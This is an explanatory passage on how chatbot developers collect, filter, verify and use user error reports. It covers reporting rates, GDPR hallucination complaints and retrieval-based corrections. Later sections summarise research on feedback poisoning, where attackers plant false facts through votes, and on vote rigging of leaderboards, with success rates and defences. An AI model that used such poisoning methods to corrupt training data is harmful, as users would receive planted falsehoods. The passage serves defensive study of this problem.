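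Reporting is easier to measure. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined Cider Chat, a coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users rated about 200 turns (0.6%) in about 120 conversations (2%), so some users rated more than one answer. By contrast, the paper's method of judging satisfaction from the tone of developers' messages could cover about 67% of conversations. Tone is a weaker sign of factual error, though, since a programmer can be annoyed by a slow tool or a correct answer.

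Most button presses may not be complaints. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), 75.7% of a large sample of ratings for Claude were positive in October 2024, and 73.4% were positive in November. According to the paper, people who rate answers are self-selected, and the conversations they rate may differ from ordinary use. Typed feedback in the WildChat and LMSYS conversations, by contrast, was mostly negative. The products and users differ, but a developer who looked only at button ratings could easily get a much more positive impression than one who read the replies.

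### An invented reporting funnel

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers. All the percentages below are invented.

| Step | Assumption | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a serious error | 5% of 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| The user notices the error | 10% of 50,000 | 5,000 |
| The user reports it | 2% of 5,000 | 100 |
| Contain no serious error | 95% of 1,000,000 | 950,000 |
| A user reports one of these by mistake | 0.01% of 950,000 | 95 |
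| **All reports** | | **195** |

Only 51% of the reports are right, even though users wrongly report just one correct answer in 10,000. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so these rare mistakes add up. A mistaken report might come from a patient who believes amoxicillin treats flu and objects when the chatbot correctly says it doesn't.

The recall of these reports is 100 out of 50,000, or 0.2%. A developer who divided all 195 reports by a million answers would estimate the error rate at about 0.02%, roughly 1/250 of the true rate.

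Multiplying by 250 wouldn't solve the problem, because the multiplier changes. The number of reports is

reports = answers × [e × n × r + (1 − e) × m]

Here e is the share of answers with an error, n is the share of errors that users notice, r is the share of noticed errors that they report, and m is the share of correct answers that they report by mistake. The developer knows the number of answers and the number of reports, which isn't enough to work out e.

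| What changes | True reports | Mistaken reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 95 | 195 |
| The error rate halves to 2.5% | 50 | about 98 | about 148 |
| Users notice 20% of errors instead of 10% | 200 | 95 | 295 |
| The error rate doubles to 10%, but users notice only 5% of errors | 100 | 90 | 190 |

In the last row, the chatbot makes twice as many errors and gets slightly fewer reports. This could happen if a new model wrote more persuasively or made subtler mistakes. Reports could also rise by half without any change in the model, perhaps because a news story made users more careful.

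Selection also affects which errors the developer hears about. Suppose that 10,000 of the 50,000 errors are about things users can check themselves, such as the number of pills in a box, and that users notice 45% of these. The other 40,000 resemble the flu claim, and users notice 1.25% of them. Users still notice 5,000 errors in total and file 100 true reports, but 90 of those reports concern the first group, which contains a fifth of the errors. A developer who set priorities by counting reports would neglect errors that match users' own false beliefs.

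A confirmed user report proves that a particular error happened, so 100 confirmed reports prove that at least 100 answers were wrong. If many users suddenly report the same false claim after an update, someone should investigate, whatever the overall error rate. Comparing report totals for two models, two languages or two versions of a form is much riskier, because users may notice and report errors at different rates.

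To estimate the error rate, the developer should check a random sample of answers. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 errors, and finding 50 would put the rate between roughly 3.8% and 6.5%. Annotators often miss errors, which would make that range too low, but it would still be far more accurate than an estimate from the 195 reports.

### People whom the model describes falsely

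User reports can also miss errors that affect people who never asked the question. If a chatbot tells an employer that a job applicant has a criminal record, the employer may have no reason to doubt the claim, and the applicant may never see it.

A Norwegian man discovered a false story about himself when he asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It replied that he had murdered two of his children and tried to kill a third, and it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. *AI hallucinations* (noyb, 2025) describes the complaint that noyb, a privacy group, filed on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine.

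noyb had filed its first complaint of this kind in April 2024, over a public figure's wrong date of birth. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it in response to certain prompts.

| | Birth date complaint | Murder complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 April 2024, in Austria | 20 March 2025, in Norway |
| Moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission | By January 2025 | By June 2025 |
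| Latest known state | Pending in October 2026 | Pending in late November 2026 |

The dates come from noyb's records of the 2024 and 2025 complaints and its list of AI cases. ChatGPT stopped repeating the murder story after OpenAI gave it web search, but noyb argues that the false information may remain in the model.

The law is unsettled on whether a hallucinated statement about an identifiable person always counts as personal data, a question Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026) raise in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. The answer matters because the accuracy rule covers only personal data.

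Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), people who notice false information about themselves in ChatGPT's output can ask OpenAI to correct or remove it, through a privacy website or by email, without first going to a regulator. OpenAI says it will consider the request in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI first checks that the reported information is about the person who wrote in and that the model produced a false statement. It then decides case by case what to do. If it can't correct the error, it adds the person's verified details to a blocklist that keeps the information out of ChatGPT's answers.

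The regulators found that this left gaps, especially when OpenAI couldn't verify that the information concerned the requester, as could happen with a common name. The investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired. The company told the regulators that it can now prompt the model to search for current information about a person who asks for a correction. It can also block a single detail about a public figure, which would suit a wrong birth date better than blocking everything about the person.

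OpenAI can't simply look up a person's record in the model's training data and edit it. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a separate complaint about access to data, in which OpenAI explained that it had no index linking training data to individuals. The company could search for something specific, such as an email address, but couldn't find every mention of a person.

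OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024. OpenAI completed 75,560 of them at least in part, in less than 72 hours on average. The report doesn't separate requests about false statements by ChatGPT from requests about mistakes in account details, so the figures don't show how often people complain about hallucinations or how often OpenAI fixes them.

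### What to ask for on the form

A good form saves a reviewer from having to guess what the user meant. Suppose the patient reports the error about the duration through forms of different designs:

| Design | Exact claim | User's correction | Source | Consent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs down only | No, so the reviewer has to check all six claims | No | No | Only through general terms |
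| Thumbs down and a reason menu | No, but the reviewer knows to look for a factual error | No | No | Only through general terms |
| Thumbs down and a text box | If the patient mentions it | If the patient mentions it | Rarely | Only through general terms |
| Email or bug report | If the patient describes it | If the patient mentions it | If the patient attaches the note | The patient chooses what to send |
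| Highlighting with short questions | "ten days" | "seven days" | "The doctor's note" | A separate choice |

With the last design, the reviewer can compare two words with one line of the note. The user's correction is still only a claim, so someone has to screen it before the developer relies on it. The source helps the reviewer decide how to screen it. A reviewer can look up a medical guideline, but if the patient's source is a phone call from the clinic, the reviewer can only record that the claim can't be checked.

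Consent needs particular care because the evidence is often private. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if a user rates an answer, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. In the Playground, a page where programmers try out OpenAI's models, programmers can share a bad answer if their organization allows it, along with the conversation up to that point and any uploaded files. In either case, a patient who wanted to report two wrong words could end up sharing a medical note.

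OpenAI also pays contractors to read what users share, according to Constantin's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The Canadian regulators concluded that many users of the older models were probably unaware that human trainers might review their conversations. OpenAI has agreed to warn signed-out users of ChatGPT on the web before they type their first message.

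A patient who understands all this may decide not to report an error, so reports about health, money or legal trouble could be especially scarce. A better form would let the user choose whether to show the reviewer one answer, the relevant part of the conversation or all of it. It would ask separately for permission to train on the material, so that users could refuse and still report the error.

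Each extra question will probably reduce the number of reports. The developer could require only the thumbs down, then offer highlighting and three optional questions: what the answer should have said, how the user knows, and who may read the conversation. Software can automatically record the model version, the time, and whether the model had searched the web.

Developers can compare reporting forms by showing each one to a randomly chosen group of users. *Feedback by Design* (2026) tested an interface meant to lower four barriers to giving feedback and measured, among other things, the average number of characters per message. Length is a poor measure of an error report's usefulness, since "seven days, not ten" contains everything a reviewer needs in 19 characters. Better measures would be the number of distinct errors reviewers confirm per million answers and the time they spend on each.

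## Filtering and verifying reports

Even a report as clear as "seven days, not ten" needs checking. Many reports are vaguer, and some are false. A developer who receives thousands of reports needs a fixed procedure for finding the real errors, and needs to know how many true reports the procedure discards.

### From report to confirmed error

Suppose the patient writes, "Dr Moss said seven days, not ten! And the answer is too wordy." The developer could handle this report in seven steps:

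| Step | What the developer does | Result for this report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove personal data | Replaces names and other identifying details with labels | "DOCTOR said seven days, not ten!" |
| 2. Group duplicates | Links reports about the same claim | The comment joins the patient's earlier thumbs down |
| 3. Separate fact from taste | Sends complaints about style elsewhere | "Too wordy" goes to whoever works on style |
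| 4. Isolate the claim | Rewrites the complaint so that it makes sense by itself | The chatbot said that the course in the note lasts ten days |
| 5. Check the evidence | Compares the claim with a source | Contradicted, because the note says seven |
| 6. Grade severity | Asks what a user who believed the claim would do | Serious, because the patient would look for three more days of pills |
| 7. Record the correction | Stores the correction with its source and date | Seven days, doctor's note of 5 May, checked on 20 May |

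Software can do much of the first four steps. For the first, OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model released in April 2026, finds and masks personal details in text. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) gives names and bank account numbers as examples. Developers can run the model on their own machines, so they don't have to send the unmasked text to another company.

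Masking can also remove the evidence needed to check a report. If the software blanked out every date, nobody could check whether the visit was on 12 May. Consistent labels such as DATE 1 and DATE 2 would at least show whether two dates match. If a chatbot falsely accuses a real person of murder, the name is part of the claim, so reports of such accusations need a separate process with restricted access.

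Grouping reports saves reviewers from checking the same claim repeatedly, but it can hide disagreement. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Intel in which GPT-4o consolidates redundant and conflicting feedback. Repeated reports are safe to merge, but if one user says seven days and another says ten, the developer should keep both reports until someone has checked the source.

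A short complaint often makes no sense without the conversation. In an example from Pelc and colleagues, a chatbot names Joe Biden as the current US president and the user replies, "Wrong, it is Donald Trump." Their system turns the reply into a full sentence and adds "as of 2025", because the chatbot's answer would once have been right.

Leaving out such limits can turn a true report into a false rule. *Iterate Until Retrieved* (Hazoom, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a support assistant that said anyone with access to the admin panel could reset a colleague's password. A user objected that in version 8.2 only users with the "Workspace Owner" role could do so. The rewritten correction keeps the version and the role. Similarly, "the note says seven days" must not be rewritten as "amoxicillin courses last seven days".

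Rewriting can also make a bad report look reliable. Pelc and colleagues do not describe any step that checks users' corrections against an independent source. If a patient wrote, "Wrong, it does treat flu," such a system could rewrite this as the clear but false statement "Amoxicillin treats flu."

The reviewer should therefore look at the source before reading the user's correction, because the correction could sway the verdict, as comments may have swayed the medical experts in Cecil and Freedman's study. The reviewer also needs a third verdict, "unresolved", for reports that nobody can check. Counting those reports as false would understate the number of errors.

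Each report needs a rough severity grade as soon as it arrives, so that reviewers see a report of a possible overdose before a backlog of complaints about a film's release date. The reviewer can correct the grade after checking the evidence.

Hazoom and colleagues store each correction with the original report, the question that led to it, the corrected answer, the time and the person responsible. An administrator or subject owner at the customer's company approves each correction before it takes effect, unless the company has chosen automatic publication. A developer should also record the evidence and the date of the check, because a correction about version 8.2 may be wrong for version 9.

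### How many reports pass the filters

Two research teams have published figures for automatic filters. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used one model to find complaints in public conversation datasets and a second to classify whether each complaint would improve the answer for other people who asked the same question. They wanted to remove personal preferences, such as a user's complaint that the pasta recipe they had asked for should have been vegan.

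Hazoom and colleagues filtered feedback on two assistants that companies were already using. One answers questions in a chat, and the other reads support tickets and suggests responses. They filtered for corrections detailed enough to turn into a reusable fact.

| | Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Hazoom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What went into the filter | Complaints found in conversations | 5,000 pieces of feedback on the two assistants |
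| What the filter asked | Would this help other users? | Does this contain a usable factual correction? |
| Share that passed | 47.9% | 42.3% for the chat assistant, 21.5% for the ticket assistant |
| Human check | One person found 86.1% of 165 verdicts right | The filter agreed with human labels 96.7% of the time on 200 other pieces of feedback |

The shares aren't comparable, because the filters started with different material and asked different questions. Neither share shows how many reports were true. Applied to some invented messages, the definitions would probably work like this:

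| Patient's message | Helps other users? | Usable correction? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amoxicillin doesn't work on flu, because flu is a virus" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The part about flu is wrong" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "You're wrong, amoxicillin does cure flu" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "My note says seven days" | Probably not | No | Yes |
| "Too wordy" | No | No | A matter of taste |

Both filters could accept the false message about flu and reject the true one about the note because it concerns a single patient. The filters suit a developer who wants corrections that will help many users. A developer who wants to find hallucinations would miss many faithfulness errors by using them, and should send complaints about a supplied document to a separate queue.

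The accuracy figures also call for caution. For Don-Yehiya and colleagues, one person checked 165 of the model's verdicts and marked about 142 right and 12 wrong. The checker didn't know enough about the subject to judge the other 11. Excluding those, the model was right 92% of the time, but the checker saw its verdict and reasoning, which may have encouraged agreement. For Hazoom and colleagues, two people labelled each of the 200 pieces of feedback, and a third settled disagreements.

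Neither figure distinguishes bad reports that the filter kept from good ones that it rejected. If the ticket assistant's filter was wrong on 3.3% of reports and all its mistakes were bad reports that it kept, bad reports would make up 3.3 of every 21.5 that passed, or 15%. If all its mistakes were good reports that it rejected, every report that passed would be usable, but the filter would have lost about 13% of the usable corrections.

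### When true reports are rare

A filter's precision also depends on the base rate, which here means the share of incoming reports that are true. Suppose a filter makes the right decision on 90% of true reports and 90% of false ones. Its precision is

precision = (b × k) ÷ (b × k + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, k is the share of true reports that the filter keeps (0.9), and f is the share of false reports that it keeps by mistake (0.1). For 1,000 reports, this gives:

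| Share of reports that are true | True reports kept | False reports kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% |
| One in five | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 69% |
| One in twenty | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 32% |
| One in a hundred | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 8% |

The filter is the same in every row, and its recall is always 90%. Precision falls because the filter lets more false reports through when there are more of them. A developer who tested the filter on equal numbers of true and false reports would expect 90% precision and might get 32% in use.

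The precision of the feedback detector that Liu, Zhang and Choi tested depended heavily on the test set. They first tried it on short extracts that all ended in a message containing feedback, and its precision was 100% because there were no ordinary messages for it to flag by mistake. On full conversations, which also contained ordinary messages, its precision was 61%.

When true reports are rare, rejecting more of the false ones is the best way to improve precision, the share of kept reports that are true. If one report in twenty is true, a filter that keeps 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones has a precision of 32%. Keeping 99% of the true reports would raise precision only to 34%, while keeping just 1% of the false ones would raise it to 83%. Adding a second filter of the same quality would raise precision to 81% if the two filters' mistakes were unrelated, but 19% of the true reports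 would be lost. If both filters are language models, they may well make the same factual errors, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

Reviewers should check a random sample of unfiltered reports to find the base rate. They should also regularly check some of the reports the filter rejects, or nobody will notice if it starts discarding complaints in Norwegian or about new products.

The base rate can change suddenly. In the invented example of a million answers, 100 of the 195 reports were true, and this filter would have about 90% precision. If a campaign sent another 1,805 false reports, only 5% of reports would be true, and precision would drop to 32%.

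### Users who are confidently wrong

Most false reports probably come from people who believe them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 responses from people's conversations with chatbots. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Users didn't always notice, and in two cases they chose the response with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another dismissed correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. These two users seem to have been equally sure of themselves. Twelve responses are too few to estimate a rate.

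*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined whether users object more often when the assistant is wrong, using WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged something the user believed. Among users who replied, 19.3% pushed back when a model judged the assistant correct, and 23.8% pushed back when it judged the assistant incorrect.

An objection is therefore weak evidence. If the assistant were wrong in one challenge out of five, learning that the user had objected would raise the chance of an error only from 20% to about 24%. A different model's judgments of 144 challenges gave a wider gap, 14% against 27%, which would raise it to about 33%. No person checked who was right, and some of the "incorrect" cases were unjustified refusals, not factual mistakes. The objections were also typed mid-conversation, and a report that cites a source should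 be more reliable.

Counting reports is unreliable when many people share a mistake. Amoxicillin doesn't treat flu, even if 300 patients insist that it does. Many reports are a reason to check a claim sooner, but they can't replace the check.

### Separating helpful users from trolls

Some users send false feedback on purpose. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to filter out these trolls. Users in the study labelled chat messages as safe or unsafe, not true or false. In the main test, half of the simulated users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, and each training set had only 200 messages.

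To find the trolls, the researchers trained a model on part of the data, had it predict the remaining labels, and compared its predictions with the users' labels. Usually, the best method was to remove all data from users who disagreed with the model too often, and then remove individual suspicious labels from everyone else.

| Labels used to train the final classifier | Error rate |
|---|---|
| All labels, with no trolls among the users | 4% |
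| All labels, when half the users were trolls | 31% |
| After removing suspicious users | 23% |
| After removing suspicious labels | 19% |
| After removing both | 12% |
| After removing exactly the trolls' bad labels | 8% |

Removing both worked well, but nearly half of the removed examples were not bad labels from trolls. Filtering error reports this way would discard many honest ones.

None of the methods helped against trolls who sent only harmful messages that were hard to recognize and marked them all as safe. The error rate was 21% without filtering, and most methods raised it, in one case to 38%. The model had no correctly labelled examples of such messages to learn from.

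Factual reports have a similar weakness. If the model generates the false claim that amoxicillin treats flu, users who correct it will look like trolls because they disagree with the model. A developer should judge users by how many of their past reports reviewers confirmed against a source, not by how often they agree with the model.

Ju and colleagues also examined real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta. Crowd workers rated 31% of users' messages as poor, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, as rude or inappropriate. Rude messages aren't the same as false reports, so these figures don't measure how many reports are hostile.

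Another approach is to ask several users about the same item. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) found that a statistical method could infer the right labels even when most users were trolls, as long as the trolls were consistent. Trolls who answered at random did more damage, probably because consistent lies form a pattern that the method can use.

*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) considers people who are honest on some topics and hostile on others. It proves that when most people are hostile on a topic, no way of combining everyone's feedback can reveal the truth, and that outside checks are both necessary and sufficient to find it. Suppose 70 accounts say a patient's course of treatment lasts ten days and 30 say seven. The votes would look the same whether the 70 were right or lying, but checking the patient's note would show which answer is correct.

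### Campaigns and planted facts

Annotators and users may also misreport their preferences to steer a model, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. For example, a drug company might want a chatbot to recommend its product, or a political group might want it to repeat a rumor.

Coordinated votes can change chatbot rankings. In a simulation of Chatbot Arena, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that roughly a thousand votes could move a model up or down the rankings. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds were enough in a simulation with about 1.7 million existing votes. Chatbot Arena's operators said at the time that they knew of no real attempts.

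If a developer trains a model on users' votes, false votes can also change what the model states as fact. This is one form of poisoning, which means corrupting a model through the data it learns from. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who, like any user, could only write prompts and vote on the answers. They trained small open models on a mixture of the attacker's votes and ordinary feedback.

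In one test, the model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal. It chose the false one 5% of the time before training and 51 to 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Another test used true and false financial news. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% with none. The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share, so a developer can't rely on honest feedback to offset their effect.

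The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers, which is how people normally use a chatbot. False claims about the animal and the news appeared only after a much larger amount of malicious feedback. When half of 10,000 examples were malicious, 16% of answers contained the false claims. A second training method also gave much lower figures, 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open answers, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable. They tested models with about 7 billion parameters and no commercial safeguards, so the results show a weakness in this kind of training but not how easily someone could exploit it in ChatGPT or Claude.

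Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed after the attack, so a developer who ran only broad tests before releasing an update could miss a planted fact.

### Defenses against false feedback

No single defense stops every kind of false report, so a developer needs several:

| Defense | What it makes harder | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Logins, rate limits and bot checks | One person sending thousands of reports | Many real people acting together |
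| Alerts for unusual patterns | Sudden or automated campaigns | Slow campaigns from many places |
| Less weight for users with many rejected reports | Repeat offenders | New accounts |
| A limit on training examples about one claim | Large numbers of votes for one falsehood | Smaller attacks |
| Training methods that tolerate some false votes | A limited number of reversed choices | Attacks above that limit |
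| Checking each correction against a source | False corrections, honest or hostile | Claims that no available source can settle |

When *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* appeared, Chatbot Arena already had rate limits, bot protection and software to detect malicious users, and was adding logins. The vote-rigging paper tested several defenses and concluded that stronger ones were needed. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes training methods designed to withstand a limited number of reversed preferences.

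*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists patterns that warrant an alert, including bursts of feedback, feedback at fixed intervals, and a sudden shift in ratings from one region, such as a 400% rise in five-star ratings for one tool. Honest users can produce some of the same patterns. If an update makes a chatbot misread prescriptions, hundreds of patients might complain on the same day. An alert should therefore send the reports to a reviewer instead of deleting them.

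The most reliable protection is to keep users' votes and corrections on factual matters out of training until reviewers have checked them. Reviewers would use the reports to choose which claims to examine, then rely on evidence to decide what the model should learn. A campaign of false reports could still waste their time, but it could plant a false claim only by fooling the reviewers or their sources.

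Some false corrections will get through anyway. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that defenses against poisoning require both records of where data came from and tests that compare a model's behavior before and after a change. If a developer later discovers that 40 accounts belonged to one campaign, they can use the records to find and recheck every correction those accounts supplied.

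## Using reports to correct and retrain the system

After a reviewer confirms a report that the chatbot wrongly said amoxicillin treats flu, the developer still has to stop the chatbot from repeating the error. The developer can either store the correction where the system will find it before it answers, or change the model by training it on corrected answers or users' preferences.

| | Storing a correction | Retraining the model |
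|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes, once someone has approved the correction | Usually weeks or months |
| Reach | Only questions for which the system finds the correction | Potentially every conversation |
| Side effects | The correction can go out of date or displace something useful | Unrelated skills and tone can change |
| Undoing it | Delete one entry | Restore an earlier model and lose its successor's other improvements |

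### Rewriting a correction until the system finds it

Many company chatbots search a collection of documents before answering and pass the best matches to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Adding a correction to the collection is easy, but getting the system to find it is harder. The companies that Hazoom and colleagues worked with had a median of about 450,000 documents, and some had several million.

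Their system turns an objection, such as the user's point that only a "Workspace Owner" can reset a colleague's password, into a new entry with a title and one to three sentences. It leaves the company's own documents alone, because changing one sentence could break a longer procedure. It then tests and rewrites the entry:

1. A model adds five sample questions that the entry should answer, such as "Which role is required to reset passwords in v8.2?"
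2. The system puts the entry in the company's collection.
3. It asks the assistant the user's original question and three to five rewordings that don't appear in the entry.
4. It checks whether the assistant found the entry each time and cited it.
5. If a check fails, a model looks at the failed question, the assistant's answer and the documents that ranked higher. It rewrites the entry, under instructions to add no new facts, and the system tests it again, for up to three rounds.

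The password entry failed on "user reset isn't working for my team lead". An article about resetting your own password ranked higher because it matched words such as "reset" and "isn't working". After the model added the phrase "another user's" and a sample question about a greyed-out button, the entry passed every test. Of 100 corrections, 56 passed in the first round, 32 in the second and 12 in the third.

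| Test questions | Found, plain entry | Found, rewritten entry | Cited, plain entry | Cited, rewritten entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 real questions from past users | 52.3% | 77.3% | 41.3% | 68.1% |
| 300 rewordings by a model | 64.1% | 93.7% | 57.3% | 86.1% |
| 160 support tickets | 35.1% | 78.2% | 29.7% | 70.4% |

Most of the improvement in finding entries came from the sample questions. Adding them once, without testing, raised the share of entries found for real questions to 72.9%, and the testing loop added only another 4.4 points. The loop had a larger effect on citations, which rose from 58.9% to 68.1%.

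An assistant can find a correction and still not use it. A model judge rated 73.4% of answers to the real and reworded questions as fully reflecting the user's correction, up from 52.2% with plain entries. It also rated 11.6% of the new answers as having lost important correct content from the original answer, although some of that loss could be ordinary variation between answers.

The new entries rarely came up for unrelated questions. When Hazoom and colleagues ran 1,400 random customer questions, 20 brought up a new entry, and all 20 were about the same topic as the correction.

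In a live test, they hid the entries from a random fifth of users for five days and looked at questions likely to bring up an entry. The chance of a thumbs up fell by 11.4% relative to the trend among other users. The p-value was 0.055, slightly above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the evidence is suggestive at best. A thumbs up also measures satisfaction, and users may be satisfied with a wrong answer.

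Rewriting for search can also alter the facts. In the password example, the user said that analysts could view team members but not reset their passwords. In the final entry, the reset action is described as "hidden", but in one of the entry's sample questions it is "greyed out". These descriptions conflict, and the user gave neither. The model may have taken the details from other documents, but the person who approves an entry should check the final wording, not just the first draft, against the source. The rewriting takes under two minutes, so careful approval will probably take longer than the rest of the process.

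### Turning comments into facts and guidelines

FLARE, the system that Pelc and colleagues built at Intel, files corrections under the questions that led to them. It processes comments in batches. Suppose a patient writes, "Amoxicillin doesn't work on flu, and please use shorter sentences." A model would divide this into three parts:

| Part | Result |
|---|---|
| Question | Does amoxicillin treat flu? |
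| Fact | Amoxicillin does not treat flu |
| Guideline | Use short sentences |

When another user asks a similar question, FLARE looks for stored questions whose similarity to the new one is above a fixed cutoff. It adds the facts stored with those questions to the documents the chatbot has found, and adds the stored guidelines to the chatbot's instructions.

Pelc and colleagues tested FLARE on trivia about events in 2024 and 2025. The ordinary system named Mikey Madison when asked which 2025 Oscar winner was the first American of Dominican descent to win an acting award. When given a fact from earlier feedback, it correctly named Zoe Saldaña. Across 30 questions, the average score rose from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5. The researchers had derived the test questions from examples that already included feedback, so the gain shows that FLARE can reuse an answer someone has supplied but is little evidence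 of how it performs on questions nobody has corrected.

The test on Intel's own support system was more realistic. Over one year, users had left 210 comments on answers they marked as bad, and the researchers reworded 80 of the original questions. FLARE found a relevant comment for 76 of them (95%), but its answers used the feedback only 61% of the time. In one case, a user had explained that a manufacturer used models a and b but not c, yet FLARE's new answer listed all three.

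Pelc and colleagues suspect that important details get lost when FLARE pastes comments into the model's input. They also point out that FLARE gives every comment above the cutoff equal weight, regardless of the writer's expertise or the comment's age. It could therefore include an outdated comment while leaving out an engineer's recent correction that falls just below the cutoff.

The guidelines also put text from one user's comment into the instructions for other people's conversations, so a hostile user might be able to change how the chatbot behaves as well as its answers on one topic. A developer could reduce this risk by choosing guidelines from a fixed list, such as "shorter" or "more formal", instead of letting a model write new ones from users' comments.

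Neither system would fix the error about the ten days. The correction applies to only one patient, and the chatbot already had the right document. Reducing that kind of error means changing the instructions or the model.

### Does user feedback teach models anything?

Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether using the content of users' complaints produces better training data. They took conversations in which users had complained and used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write new answers. The model saw the complaint and the original answer in one version, and only the user's request in the other. They then trained two older models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 conversations at a time.

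They tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer and more complex. GPT-4 graded both tests, which use different scales.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint shown | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
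| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint helped in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons but hurt in all four on WildBench. Vicuna scored 26.0 on WildBench before training and slightly lower after training on answers that took account of complaints. Mistral improved a great deal whether or not the complaint was shown, which suggests most of its gain came from copying a stronger model.

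Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench questions. A model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow these clear instructions less closely. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the evaluation is to blame. They took 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations and had a model revise each criticized answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the complaint and judged whether each revision had addressed it. Gemini also compared the two revisions without being shown the complaint.

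| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved the issue without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Resolved the issue with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Cases where only the revision with the complaint resolved it | 215 | 274 |
| In those cases, judge preferred the revision that resolved it | 34% | 54% |
| In those cases, judge preferred the other revision | 63% | 41% |

If this is right, a developer who compares answers with such a judge could discard useful feedback because the judge can't detect what the feedback fixed. An experiment by Liu, Zhang and Choi also suggests this. In the LMSYS conversations, a reward model rated the answer written with the complaint higher 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, but only 19% when it wasn't. Even when the reward model was given the complaint, though, the feedback gave no advantage.

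The figures from real conversations depend on the judge's decisions that issues were resolved, and human annotators who checked 63 of those decisions often disagreed with them (kappa was 0.24). Most of the decisions could still be correct, but they also determine which cases make up the 215 and 274 decisive ones. Selecting cases where two verdicts differ tends to raise the share of mistakes.

Suppose that in 800 of the 1,000 cases the two revisions were really equal, with both fixing the problem or neither fixing it. If the judge were wrong about one revision in ten, independently each time, it would still report that only the revision with the complaint had worked in

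800 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 72 cases

That would be 72 of the 215 decisive cases for Gemini 3 Flash, or about a third. In those cases, the judge would have no reason to prefer the supposedly fixed answer, so the 34% could make it look worse than it is.

The measure also doesn't distinguish true corrections from false ones. If a user wrote, "You're wrong, amoxicillin does cure flu," a revision that repeated this false claim would address the complaint and could count as a success. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that a response can address real feedback without fixing the problem, and they call the measure an approximation.

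Their experiment with planted errors is stronger evidence. They took good answers to difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had a model insert known mistakes, such as swapping a cause with its effect. Here the judge agreed well with people (kappa 0.81). Feedback that explained the mistake raised the share of mistakes fixed from 86% to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 49% to 81% for Qwen3-8B. In decisive cases, the judge preferred the corrected answer 55% of the time for Gemini and 81% for Qwen. A capable judge can therefore miss a real correction, especially when the mistake is hard to spot. The 34% figure is too uncertain to show how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

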